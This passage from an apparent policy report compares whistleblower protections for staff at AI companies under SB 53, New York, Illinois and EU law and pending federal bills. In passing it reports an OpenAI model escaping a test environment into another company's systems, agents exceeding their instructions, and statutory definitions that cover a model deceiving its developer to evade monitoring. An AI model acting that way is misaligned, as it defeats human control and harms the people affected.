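| Beiermeister, 2026 | Not publicly | Not as far as is known | Dismissed | Nothing known |
| Two employees on monitoring, 2026 | Not publicly | Not as far as is known | Unknown | No extra security followed, they said |
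| Robinson, 2026 | No | No | Resigned | Nothing known |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | No | Addressed to the US government, but not a complaint | No link to departures known | Two companies endorsed it |
| Staff who spoke to Axios, 2026 | Not publicly | Not as far as is known | Unknown | Nothing known |

Most of the whistleblower laws in force in 2024 protected only reports of lawbreaking, and none of the eight cases clearly rested on a breach of law. Jones came closest, because he thought the app's age rating was wrong and the FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers. Only Jones is known to have taken a safety concern to a regulator. OpenAI employees also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2024, but about restrictive contracts rather than a dangerous product.

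Three cases ended in a departure, and all three are among the four cases about a single named person. Two of the departures were dismissals that the company and the employee explain differently. These four cases are too few to establish how often AI whistleblowers lose or leave their jobs. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. They are not a random sample, because Robinson's case became public when he resigned and is in the table partly for that reason.

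Nearly all the cases involve OpenAI. It may treat critics worse than other developers do, but it also attracts more press attention than most of them, and its former staff may speak more freely now that it has dropped most of its non-disparagement terms. A company could have no public cases because its internal channel works very well or because its staff are too afraid to speak out.

### Successes that stay private

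A concern that changes a decision seldom becomes news. The employee has no reason to call a journalist, and the company would have to admit the fault to announce that it had fixed it.

OpenAI provided a partial exception in autumn 2026, when an internal safety judgement led it to delay the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model did not meet the company's safety standards, 630 KHOW reported. However, OpenAI did not describe any disagreement, so the delay does not show what would have happened if Altman had wanted to release the model. OpenAI was also under heavy criticism at the time for agents that had exceeded their instructions, and announcing a delay made the company look careful.

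An invented example shows how badly the public record can mislead. Suppose that staff at each of two companies raise concerns. The first company acts on 900 and rejects 100. Only 1% of the accepted concerns become public, but 9% of the rejected ones do, because frustrated employees talk:

accepted concerns that become public = 900 × 1% = 9

rejected concerns that become public = 100 × 9% = 9

The second company acts on 450 concerns and rejects 450, and 2% of each group become public, which again makes nine successes and nine failures. A newspaper reader would see identical records, although the first company rejected a tenth of its employees' concerns and the second rejected half.

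Failures can stay hidden too. An employee may accept a settlement that forbids them to discuss the case, or may stop raising concerns after seeing a colleague dismissed. Employees who go public are more likely to have savings, an established reputation or another job offer. The public cases may make internal reporting look less effective than it is and leave out the people with the most to lose.

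## Whistleblower laws in force in the United States and Europe

American employers can usually dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so an employee who warns of a danger needs protection from a statute that covers the warning. Coverage depends on who the employee is, what the warning is about and who receives it. How well the statute protects the employee depends on what it forbids the employer to do, who has to prove what in court, and what remedies an employee who wins can get.

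The imagined engineer at OpenAI discovers that the head of research has allowed tests without proper monitoring. Whether OpenAI could legally fire the engineer for reporting this depends on the engineer's duties, the wording of OpenAI's safety framework and where the engineer works.

### Federal protection for reports of fraud

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of companies with publicly traded shares or bonds, and of those companies' contractors. It covers reports to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress about suspected fraud against shareholders, some other kinds of fraud and breaches of the SEC's rules. An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and can get the job back, along with lost pay and legal costs.

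The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also helps staff at private companies, which can break securities law when they sell shares to investors. Employees who face retaliation can go straight to court and recover double their lost pay. But the Supreme Court held in 2018 that the Act's ban on retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Most whistleblowers tell a manager first, and those who lose their jobs before contacting the SEC would have no claim under the Act.

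Neither Act protects the engineer unless the missing monitoring also deceived investors or broke an SEC rule. When OpenAI postponed selling shares to the public in September 2026, it also delayed full Sarbanes-Oxley protection for its staff.

### Dangers that break no law

State laws cover more subjects. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which Kodama and Chen quote, protects employees who report a suspected breach of any state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. They can report to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. The report can be mistaken if they had reasonable cause for their belief, but there has to be a law that the employer might have broken. Before 2026 California had no statute on how companies should test frontier models, so an engineer who reported that monitoring was missing would have struggled to name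 a law the company might have broken.

Limiting protection to reports of lawbreaking is defensible, because a court can decide whether a company broke a rule more easily than whether an engineer's fear was justified, and managers must sometimes overrule people who are merely cautious. The limit works badly when a technology changes faster than the statutes, because existing law is least likely to cover the newest dangers.

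New York's statute used to be even narrower. The earlier text, reproduced in Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740*, covered only health care fraud and violations that endangered public health or safety. The employee also had to prove that the employer had actually broken the law, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Since 26 January 2022, employees have needed only a reasonable belief that there is a breach of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", so an engineer in New York does not need to name a law.

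The current version of New York's whistleblower law, the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* (2022), protects former employees and individual contractors as well as current employees. They can report to a supervisor or to any public body, including Congress, a court, the police or a regulator. The employer may not dismiss, demote or threaten them, or damage a former employee's chances of finding other work. It also may not threaten to report someone to the immigration authorities, which matters in an industry that recruits researchers internationally.

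Before going to a public body, an employee must normally tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. This condition does not apply if the danger is imminent and serious, if the company would probably destroy the evidence, or if the supervisor already knows and will not act. The engineer could probably rely on the last exception, because the head of research approved the tests.

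An employee has two years to sue and can request a jury trial. The court can order the company to reinstate the employee, pay lost wages and legal fees, and pay a penalty of up to $10,000. It can add punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful or malicious. The company has a defence if it acted on other grounds, and the statute does not set an especially high standard for proving this. The court can also order the employee to pay the company's legal fees if the claim had no basis.

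The requirement that the danger be "specific" may also be hard to meet. A lack of monitoring does not hurt anyone by itself, and a judge might consider the danger too speculative if the engineer could not explain what the model was likely to do.

### Whom SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) was the first state law written to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Its whistleblower chapter bans retaliation by any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, regardless of the company's revenue.

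The chapter protects a "covered employee", defined as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include injury caused by a model escaping its developer's control, harm from any catastrophic risk that comes about, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers set during training) that leads to injury or loss of property. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

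Safety researchers who test for dangerous abilities clearly meet the definition. An engineer who keeps the training computers running might not, even if they are the first to notice that monitoring is off. The definition does not mention contractors, advisers or former staff. Shane Jones, the Microsoft engineer who tested an image generator in his spare time, would have struggled to meet it because the testing was not part of his job. Companies write the job descriptions, so a narrow one could become a company's first defence in court.

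### What they may report

A covered employee may report a breach of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that comes from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

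The threshold depends more on the size of the possible disaster than on the expected harm. A model that was certain to kill 40 people would fall below it, while one with a small but material chance of killing 60 could exceed it. Harms from separate incidents are not added together, so a chatbot that endangered thousands of teenagers one at a time would not meet the threshold.

SB 53 also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. Caitlin Kalinowski, who left OpenAI over its agreement with the Pentagon, could not have relied on the danger provision if the military uses she feared were legal. No part of the Act applies where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body, which could affect staff on government projects.

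Reports of lawbreaking may prove more useful than reports of danger. SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework binding, so violating the framework is now illegal. Kodama and Chen point out that section 1102.5 lets every employee in California report such violations, not just those responsible for risk. If OpenAI's framework promised monitoring during tests, the engineer would be protected regardless of job description or how small the danger was. The same rule gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since vague promises leave employees with fewer violations to report, and a loophole can leave a whistleblower unprotected.

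### Where they may take it

Covered employees may report a problem to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. They can use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. Their reports are exempt from public records requests, though officials may pass them to other parts of government after considering the risk to trade secrets and security.

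The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives developers' own incident reports and risk summaries. An employee who wants to correct a misleading summary can report it there under section 1102.5 if the company has broken the law, but has to report a danger that breaks no law to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The list also omits journalists and independent safety organisations. The Wall Street Journal reported that the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 had given information to an outside safety group. If they did, this chapter would not have protected that disclosure.

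A developer may not make or enforce any rule or contract that stops a covered employee from making these reports. Like the SEC's Rule 21F-17, this ban applies even if nobody enforces the contract. The exit terms OpenAI used until 2024 would now be illegal insofar as they kept risk staff from talking to officials. But a contract could still forbid these staff from criticising the company in public, which was the term Daniel Kokotajlo refused to accept.

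Companies must also tell covered employees about their rights, either with a permanent workplace notice or in writing once a year. A company that chooses the yearly notice must make sure each covered employee acknowledges it. These notices address the ignorance that AIWI found among staff, at least for those the company considers covered.

### The anonymous channel

A frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must run a process for covered employees to report anonymously. It must give the person who reported monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that person.

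Some companies' policies have promised less than SB 53 requires. OpenAI's policy does not provide for monthly updates on safety concerns, so the company needs a separate practice for reports that fall under SB 53. xAI's policy in late 2025 covered only breaches of law, but the act requires a large developer's channel to cover more than that.

The duty to inform directors resembles the Exxon rule, since a manager can no longer keep a report from the board by ignoring it. But a report filed the day after a quarterly update might take three months to reach the board. At a rate of one major release every 110 days, the model in question could easily be on sale by then. The exception for accused officers is also narrow. If the engineer reported the missing monitoring without accusing the head of research, and the head of research was an officer, the report would go to the person who approved the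 tests.

The channel accepts reports from anyone who believes in good faith that a danger exists, but the ban on retaliation protects only those with reasonable cause for that belief. An employee with little evidence could therefore use the channel properly and still be unprotected if the company identified them. The Act's penalty of up to $1 million does not apply to retaliation or a failure to run the channel unless the company has also broken a promise in its framework.

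### Proving retaliation in court

SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove than it would be under ordinary civil rules. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed the employee anyway. That would be enough under a more-likely-than-not standard, but clear and convincing evidence requires considerably more certainty, so the company would lose.

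This rule could determine the outcome of a dispute like the one over Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal from OpenAI, but it would not have helped Beiermeister because sexual content in a chatbot is not a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

The employee can also ask for a temporary injunction, an order that restrains the company while the case continues. The court must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. When considering a temporary order, it must take into account whether the retaliation will frighten other covered employees. The order stays in effect during an appeal. Early relief matters because the model a safety researcher warned about may be obsolete after two years of litigation. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. The chapter sets no amount for damages, but the employee can combine its remedies with those in other state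 laws.

Beginning on 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish annual anonymised figures on covered employees' reports. These should give the first official count of how many people have used the law, but will not include reports made only within the companies.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower provisions. An early draft published by the New York State Senate would have let contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers tell the developer or the state's attorney general about an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, whether or not the developer had broken the law. An employee who suffered retaliation could have received up to $10,000.

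Legislators removed that section before the governor signed the bill in December 2025, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) dates the removal to the March 2026 amendments, but the list of sections in Public.Law's *Responsible Ai Safety and Education (raise) Act* supports the earlier date. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, contains no such protection.

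According to MultiState, the sponsor, Alex Bores, said his office believed that New York's labour law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in the deleted section. "Most" is fair, because section 740 of that law protects contractors and former staff and covers dangers far smaller than a catastrophe. It also protects more people from more kinds of retaliation than California's AI-specific law does. But it does not require an anonymous channel or updates to the reporter, does not directly ban restrictive contracts, and does not cover unpaid advisers. These gaps matter less because, as MultiState notes, most of the major developers are in California.

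Illinois copied California's approach. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and its whistleblower provisions take effect on 1 January 2027. Its anonymous channel is almost identical to the one in California's SB 53, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents it as an advance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also uses the same narrow definition of a covered employee and the same threshold for catastrophic risk. It improves on SB 53 by adding the state's emergency management agency to the list of officials who can receive a report.

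The Illinois law lacks California's rules on the burden of proof, injunctions and legal fees, and it gives individuals no right to sue, so an employee would have to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act. That Act protects any employee who tells a government agency, a supervisor or a board member about a substantial and specific danger, even if no law has been broken. The engineer would therefore have better protection in Illinois than in California if the monitoring problem fell short of a catastrophe and broke no promise in the framework.

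SB 315 also adds a line to the Whistleblower Act forbidding retaliation against employees who disclose a breach of the new AI law in good faith. The Act's main protections specify which officials or managers may receive a report, but this line does not. A court might therefore read it as covering disclosures to journalists, which would make it much broader than California's law. The law exempts employees' reports from freedom of information requests but cites the wrong section. Judges would probably treat this as a drafting error, but employees might not want to rely on that.

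California, New York and Illinois were the only states with comprehensive frontier AI laws in July 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* mentions a similar bill in Michigan. Congress could override the state laws, as the White House has urged, and California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### Article 87 and the Whistleblower Directive

Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act applies the existing 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act, instead of setting separate whistleblower rules for AI. According to Kodama and Chen's timetable, this protection started in August 2026.

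The EU Whistleblower Directive covers contractors, trainees, shareholders, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They can report inside the company or go directly to a public authority. They can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if there is an imminent danger to the public interest. Once a person shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify what it did. A contract cannot waive these rights. Each member state sets its own penalties and compensation.

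The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of law, including acts that defeat a law's purpose, but not people who report a danger that involves no breach. This gap matters less than it did in California before SB 53 because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer that ignored a serious danger would probably be violating that duty, and an engineer could report it as a breach.

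The European AI Office, which supervises these developers, has an online tool for whistleblowers. The tool was open when Kodama and Chen described it in January 2026, about six months before the legal protection began. Anyone who used it in that period to report a breach of the AI Act had to rely on other laws or anonymity for protection.

### Staff outside the European Union

Not everyone who can reach the AI Office's online tool can use it safely. Kodama and Chen explain that the directive protects only employees whose contracts are governed by EU law, which excludes most staff in San Francisco. SB 53 does not protect those staff when they report to the AI Office either, because its list of permitted recipients includes no foreign regulator.

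The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly fills the gap. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate against "any person" who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from their models, if the person obtained it through work for the company and has reasonable grounds to believe it. The promise also applies outside Europe and to risks that involve no breach of law. It covers negative evaluations and hostile working conditions, the kind of subtle retaliation that Boeing's engineers described. Meta has not signed, so its staff do not benefit from the promise.

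The promise is weaker than a statute because the companies made it to the European Commission rather than to their employees. An engineer in California could complain to the AI Office that OpenAI had broken the code, but the code itself does not let the engineer claim lost pay.

The directive does not cover Google DeepMind's staff in London either, since Britain has left the EU. Since 1999, British law has protected workers who disclose a reasonable belief that someone's health or safety is in danger, provided the disclosure is in the public interest. The law does not require a breach of law or a minimum number of casualties, and it voids any agreement that prevents a protected disclosure.

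| Law | Whom it protects | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Who outside the company can receive a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Staff of publicly traded companies and their contractors | No | Federal agencies and Congress |
| Dodd-Frank | People who report to the SEC | No | The SEC |
| California, section 1102.5 | All employees | No | Government agencies |
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Only if catastrophic | Attorney General and federal authorities |
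| New York, section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Yes | Any US public body |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | All employees | Yes | Government agencies |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Only if catastrophic | Emergency management agency, Attorney General and federal authorities |
| EU directive, through Article 87 | Workers in a broad sense, under EU law | Not by itself | Public authorities, and the public in some cases |

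### Permission without a duty

None of these protections requires an insider to report anything. If OpenAI's chief executive rejected a warning from the Safety Advisory Group, SB 53 would protect a member who told the Attorney General, as long as the danger was catastrophic or the decision broke the law. A member who said nothing would break no law, whereas in Braithwaite's model a compliance director who stayed silent after such an override would commit a crime.

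A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose five people know about an override and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others:

chance that the authorities hear of it = 1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

Raising the chance to 90% would take 22 such people, or one director who obeyed a duty to report nine times out of ten. It is also optimistic to assume that people decide independently, since colleagues who fear the same manager may all stay silent. An executive who expects trouble can also involve fewer people in the decision.

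A duty to report would also let a compliance director tell the chief executive, before the decision, that an override would have to be reported, without seeming disloyal or making a threat. An employee who is only permitted to report has to choose to oppose the company, and the chief executive can hope that they will not.

SB 53's one compulsory step is sharing reports with directors every quarter, and the law does not require the reports to go any further. Its definition of a covered employee is too narrow for a general whistleblower law, but it fits the people who would make up a compliance unit fairly well. California could require each large developer to make one of them responsible for reporting overrides to the Attorney General. That person would still need protection from retaliation, because a company can resent a mandatory report as much as a voluntary one.

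## Whistleblower protections in bills before the US Congress

An engineer who warns an official about a dangerous model has different rights in California, New York and Illinois, and few rights in most other states unless the company has broken a law. A federal statute could give engineers in every state the same protection. Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the first bill written for this purpose, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in May 2025 with two Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors. The House has a companion bill, H.R.3460.

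Congress often protects whistleblowers one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* cites nuclear energy in 1978 and the airlines as earlier examples. Senator Chris Coons, a Democratic co-sponsor of the bill, argued that technology companies know much more about the dangers of their products than regulators or the public do (Office of Sen. Coons, 2025).

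### What an employee could report

The Act covers breaches of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI, as well as security lapses that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about foreign spies would probably have qualified, but sharing a document with outside researchers, as he also did, would not.

The most important provision covers a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law forbids the danger. LawAI, a legal think tank, judged the bill favourably mainly for this reason. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal government employees, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe. An engineer who could name the model,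 the missing safeguard and the likely harm would have a much better case than one who only had a general fear of AI.

The words about the company's response are new to federal whistleblower law. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) recommends that Congress delete them, because the employee would have to establish both a danger and a poor response. The company could also point to almost anything it had done as an appropriate response. The bill does protect anyone who reasonably believes that the company failed to respond appropriately, even if they are mistaken, which lightens the employee's burden. But it does not define "appropriately", and a frightened employee may be unwilling to report until the meaning is settled.

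The Act would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their duties. It would apply to any business, regardless of its revenue or computing power. It would protect reports to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to investigate, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress, but not to a journalist.

### From complaint to compensation

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, under the procedure that airline workers already use. The burden of proof would be the same as under California's SB 53. If the department had not decided within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial.

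Gitau and colleagues praise the bill's time limits as generous. They read them as six years from the retaliation or three years from the discovery of the key facts, whichever is later, up to a maximum of ten years. But those limits apply only to the court case. The airline procedure allows 90 days for the complaint to the department, and the bill sets no other deadline for that step. An employee who relied on the six-year limit could therefore miss the complaint deadline and lose the chance to go to court.

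An employee who won would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

### The defence bill

The Act has made little progress by itself. By May 2026 it had seven sponsors, but BillTrack50 showed no action since the Senate sent it to a committee on the day it was introduced.

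In June 2026 Grassley and Coons submitted nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. An amendment to that bill can become law without passing separately. Sayidali and colleagues write that the amendment strengthens the Act by covering contractors as well as employees, but the 2025 text already covered independent contractors, so it is unclear how much the amendment adds.

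Submitting an amendment does not guarantee a vote. The Congressional Record (2026) for 23 June alone lists more than 100 amendments, many of them to the defence bill, that were left "on the table", where senators could take them up later or ignore them. On 20 August Sayidali and colleagues still described the defence bill as the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The amendment's status since then is unclear.

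A separate proposal for the House's defence bill would create a programme for reporting AI incidents inside the Department of Defense. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) notes that the proposal includes protected disclosures but leaves other details vague. The programme would cover the department's own use of AI, so it would do little for an engineer worried about a model a company is still testing.

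### The House bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. Its whistleblower section copies much of Grassley's bill, including the complaint procedure, double back pay and the bar on forced arbitration. But it defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law, and it omits the separate protection for reporting security lapses.

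The draft may also protect warnings of danger because it covers "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the law on federal employees, one of which includes substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A court could read this as giving private staff the same right, regardless of how the company had responded. But that law protects only government employees, so a court could equally decide that the reference does not protect anyone at OpenAI. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence that says whether private employees are covered.

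The whistleblower section seems to be missing from the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. The lawmakers' summary, as reported by Ripon Advance, lists model documentation, risk-management frameworks, audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, but no protection for staff. The bill's definitions and main duties for developers do not mention whistleblowers either.

The FRONTIER Act could still help some employees indirectly. It would require large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, so breaking one would violate federal law. In California, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code already protects employees who report violations of federal law. If Congress also passed Grassley's bill, staff in every state would be protected for reporting that a developer had broken its framework.

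Three newer proposals appeared in November and December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act draft, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues do not mention whistleblower protection in their comparison of the three. The comparison is short, so this is only weak evidence that the bills contain none.

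Whistleblower protection would make each of these bills easier to enforce. For example, the SAFE AI Act draft would let officials require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow. Employees would probably be the first to know if the company exceeded the limit. Evaluators working inside the company could ask employees about it, but answering candidly would be risky if the company could fire them for it.

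| Proposal | Stage | Whistleblower protection | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced May 2025 | Breaches of federal law, serious dangers and security lapses | Does not override them |
| Defence bill amendment | Submitted June 2026 | Nearly identical | Unclear |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, June 2026 | Breaches of federal law; dangers uncertain | Blocks laws on model development for three years |
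| FRONTIER Act, first version | Introduced July 2026 | None apparent | Would set uniform national standards |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Released November 2026 | None reported | Leaves stronger laws in force |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced late 2026 | None reported | Leaves stronger laws in force |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft, November 2026 | None reported | Leaves stronger laws in force |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will have to start again.

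### One warning under three texts

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and reached another company's systems. Suppose an employee in California had noticed beforehand that this could happen and told a manager, who let the test continue. Suppose the employee had then told an official at the Commerce Department.

SB 53 would protect the employee only if their job included managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The employee would also need reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking SB 53, for example by ignoring its own framework, or that the danger was catastrophic. A break-in at one company would normally fall far short of the catastrophic threshold of 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The employee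 would have to argue that a model able to escape could do much greater harm, and would need some evidence of this before it escaped.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not require a forecast on that scale, and the employee's job would not matter. The danger was specific because it concerned a particular model and weakness. The manager's inaction would make it reasonable to believe the company had failed to respond appropriately. If the manager had added some extra monitoring, the company could argue that this was enough.

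The case would also be weaker if the employee had gone straight to the official. The bill allows this, but the company could reply that it never had a chance to respond. The words that Gitau and colleagues want to delete could therefore push staff to report internally first, which an employee who distrusts the company may be trying to avoid.

Under the Great American AI Act draft, the employee would have to reasonably believe that the company was breaking federal law, which an unsafe test does not necessarily do. If Congress passed the draft, its rules for developers would become federal law, so the employee might be able to point to a breach of those rules. Otherwise, protection would depend on how a court interpreted the draft's reference to the law on federal employees.

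| Who warned the official | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety tester on the staff | Yes, if the danger was catastrophic or the company broke SB 53 | Yes, if the company seemed to have failed to respond appropriately | Yes, if the company seemed to be breaking federal law; otherwise uncertain |
| An engineer with no responsibility for risk | No, though section 1102.5 covers breaches of law | Same as for the tester | Same as for the tester |
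| A paid independent contractor | No | Same as for the tester | Same as for the tester |
| An unpaid outside tester | No | No | No |

Grassley's bill gives the most reliable protection of the three in this case, but none of them would have required anyone at the Commerce Department to act on the warning, so the model could still have escaped even if the employee had kept the job.

### What critics would add

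Critics of the federal bills mostly support them but want them to do more. One complaint is that the bills protect people only after they make a report. A company could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against a protected report, but it could still ask staff to sign one that appeared to forbid such reports. Gitau and colleagues propose making it illegal to ask, as the SEC's Rule 21F-17 does for reports of securities law violations.

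Another gap is that the bills cover only people whom an employer pays, although AI companies rely on independent researchers to test their models. A developer could cut off an unpaid tester's access after an embarrassing finding, and the tester would have no claim. A specialist evaluation organisation could not dismiss its researchers for a protected report about a developer, but the developer could still refuse to work with the organisation again. This gap would matter more if Congress also passed a bill that relies on private verifiers, because they would depend on developers for work.

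Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a warning about narrow coverage. According to Grassley and a co-author of its whistleblower section, the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress later amended the law to include subsidiaries.

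The bills also do not mention shares, and courts disagree about whether a dismissed employee can recover the value of shares not yet earned. For a typical Anthropic engineer, only about $240,000 to $312,000 of the $557,000 in yearly pay does not come from shares. If the engineer were out of work for a year and the court counted only that part:

double back pay = 2 × ($240,000 to $312,000) = $480,000 to $624,000

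That is close to the engineer's full pay for the year, so the doubling roughly makes up for the missing shares, but it would not cover several years of earlier shares that the company had cancelled or would not let the engineer sell. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in this way. A court might order compensation under the bills' general wording, but Sayidali and colleagues argue that Congress should name the loss of shares as a form of retaliation so that nobody has to depend on how a court reads that wording.

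Gitau and colleagues also want to stop companies from using an employee's visa to retaliate, and to protect people who go public when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. They would fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum fine would be $50 million, far more than double pay for any one engineer.

### The case for narrower protection

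Employers have reasonable objections to a broad law. Grassley's bill defines AI broadly enough to include systems "designed to think or act like a human", and it would apply to small start-ups as well as to OpenAI. Experts also disagree about which dangers are substantial. A manager who rejected a warning after careful thought could later have to persuade a jury that the company's response was appropriate. SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties is clearer, although an employee can seldom estimate in advance how many casualties an accident would cause.

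Trade secrets are a second concern. An employee could give confidential material to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and the bill sets no rules for storing it. Federal freedom of information law exempts trade secrets held by agencies from disclosure, but a careless office could still leak them. A secure government channel for technical evidence would reduce this risk.

National security gives reasons both for and against strong whistleblower protections. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Secretary of Defense issue voluntary guidance on insider threats at AI contractors. At first, a company's security staff may be unable to tell whether someone copying files is a spy or a whistleblower, and strong whistleblower protections could make them hesitate to stop a spy. However, Grassley's bill protects only lawful acts, and staff who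 report weak security make a model harder to steal.

The last objection is that some claims will be weak. An employee who expected to be dismissed for poor work could send an official a warning and then call the dismissal retaliation. The company would need clear and convincing evidence to defeat the claim, and might prefer to settle. The airline procedure gives companies some protection, because the Department of Labor must reject a complaint that does not make a basic initial case. The department can also order an employee who complains in bad faith to pay up to $1,000 towards the company's legal fees, but that amount is unlikely to deter someone on an AI engineer's salary.

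These objections apply to some of the critics' proposals more than others. Gitau and colleagues propose that the law presume retaliation whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report. This would help honest staff, but also anyone who reported just before an expected dismissal. A ban on agreements that discourage reporting could not be exploited this way. Companies would lose little from it, since they could not enforce those terms against a protected report anyway.

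### What federal preemption could remove

The Great American AI Act draft would preempt, or override, some state AI laws. It would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development includes training a model and deciding before deployment whether it meets safety thresholds. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws most at risk, which are the California, New York and Illinois laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

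The draft would leave laws of general application in place, so California's section 1102.5, New York's section 740 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act should survive. SB 53's whistleblower chapter is harder to classify. A company could argue that it specifically regulates AI developers, while an employee could reply that it regulates employment. If the company won, a safety tester who warned of a catastrophic danger could lose protection under SB 53 and receive less certain protection from the draft instead.

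Preemption could also weaken the general whistleblower laws that survived. If Congress blocked SB 53's requirement to follow a safety framework without creating an equivalent federal duty, staff in California would again have little to report under section 1102.5. New York's section 740 would be weakened less because it also covers dangers that don't involve breaking a law.

Supporters of preemption argue that one national standard would cost companies less than several different state ones. This argument is stronger for technical rules than for whistleblower protection, since a company can promise not to retaliate against anyone without building its models differently for each state. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

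As of December, the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft would all leave stronger state laws in force. Anthropic's draft bill, however, would reportedly preempt some state AI laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Grassley's bill contains no preemption clause, so Congress could pass it without removing any protection staff already have.

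## Rewards, regulators and whether whistleblowing works

Legal protection reduces what employees can lose by reporting a danger, but they still have to decide whether a report is worth the risk. In simplified form, it is worthwhile when:

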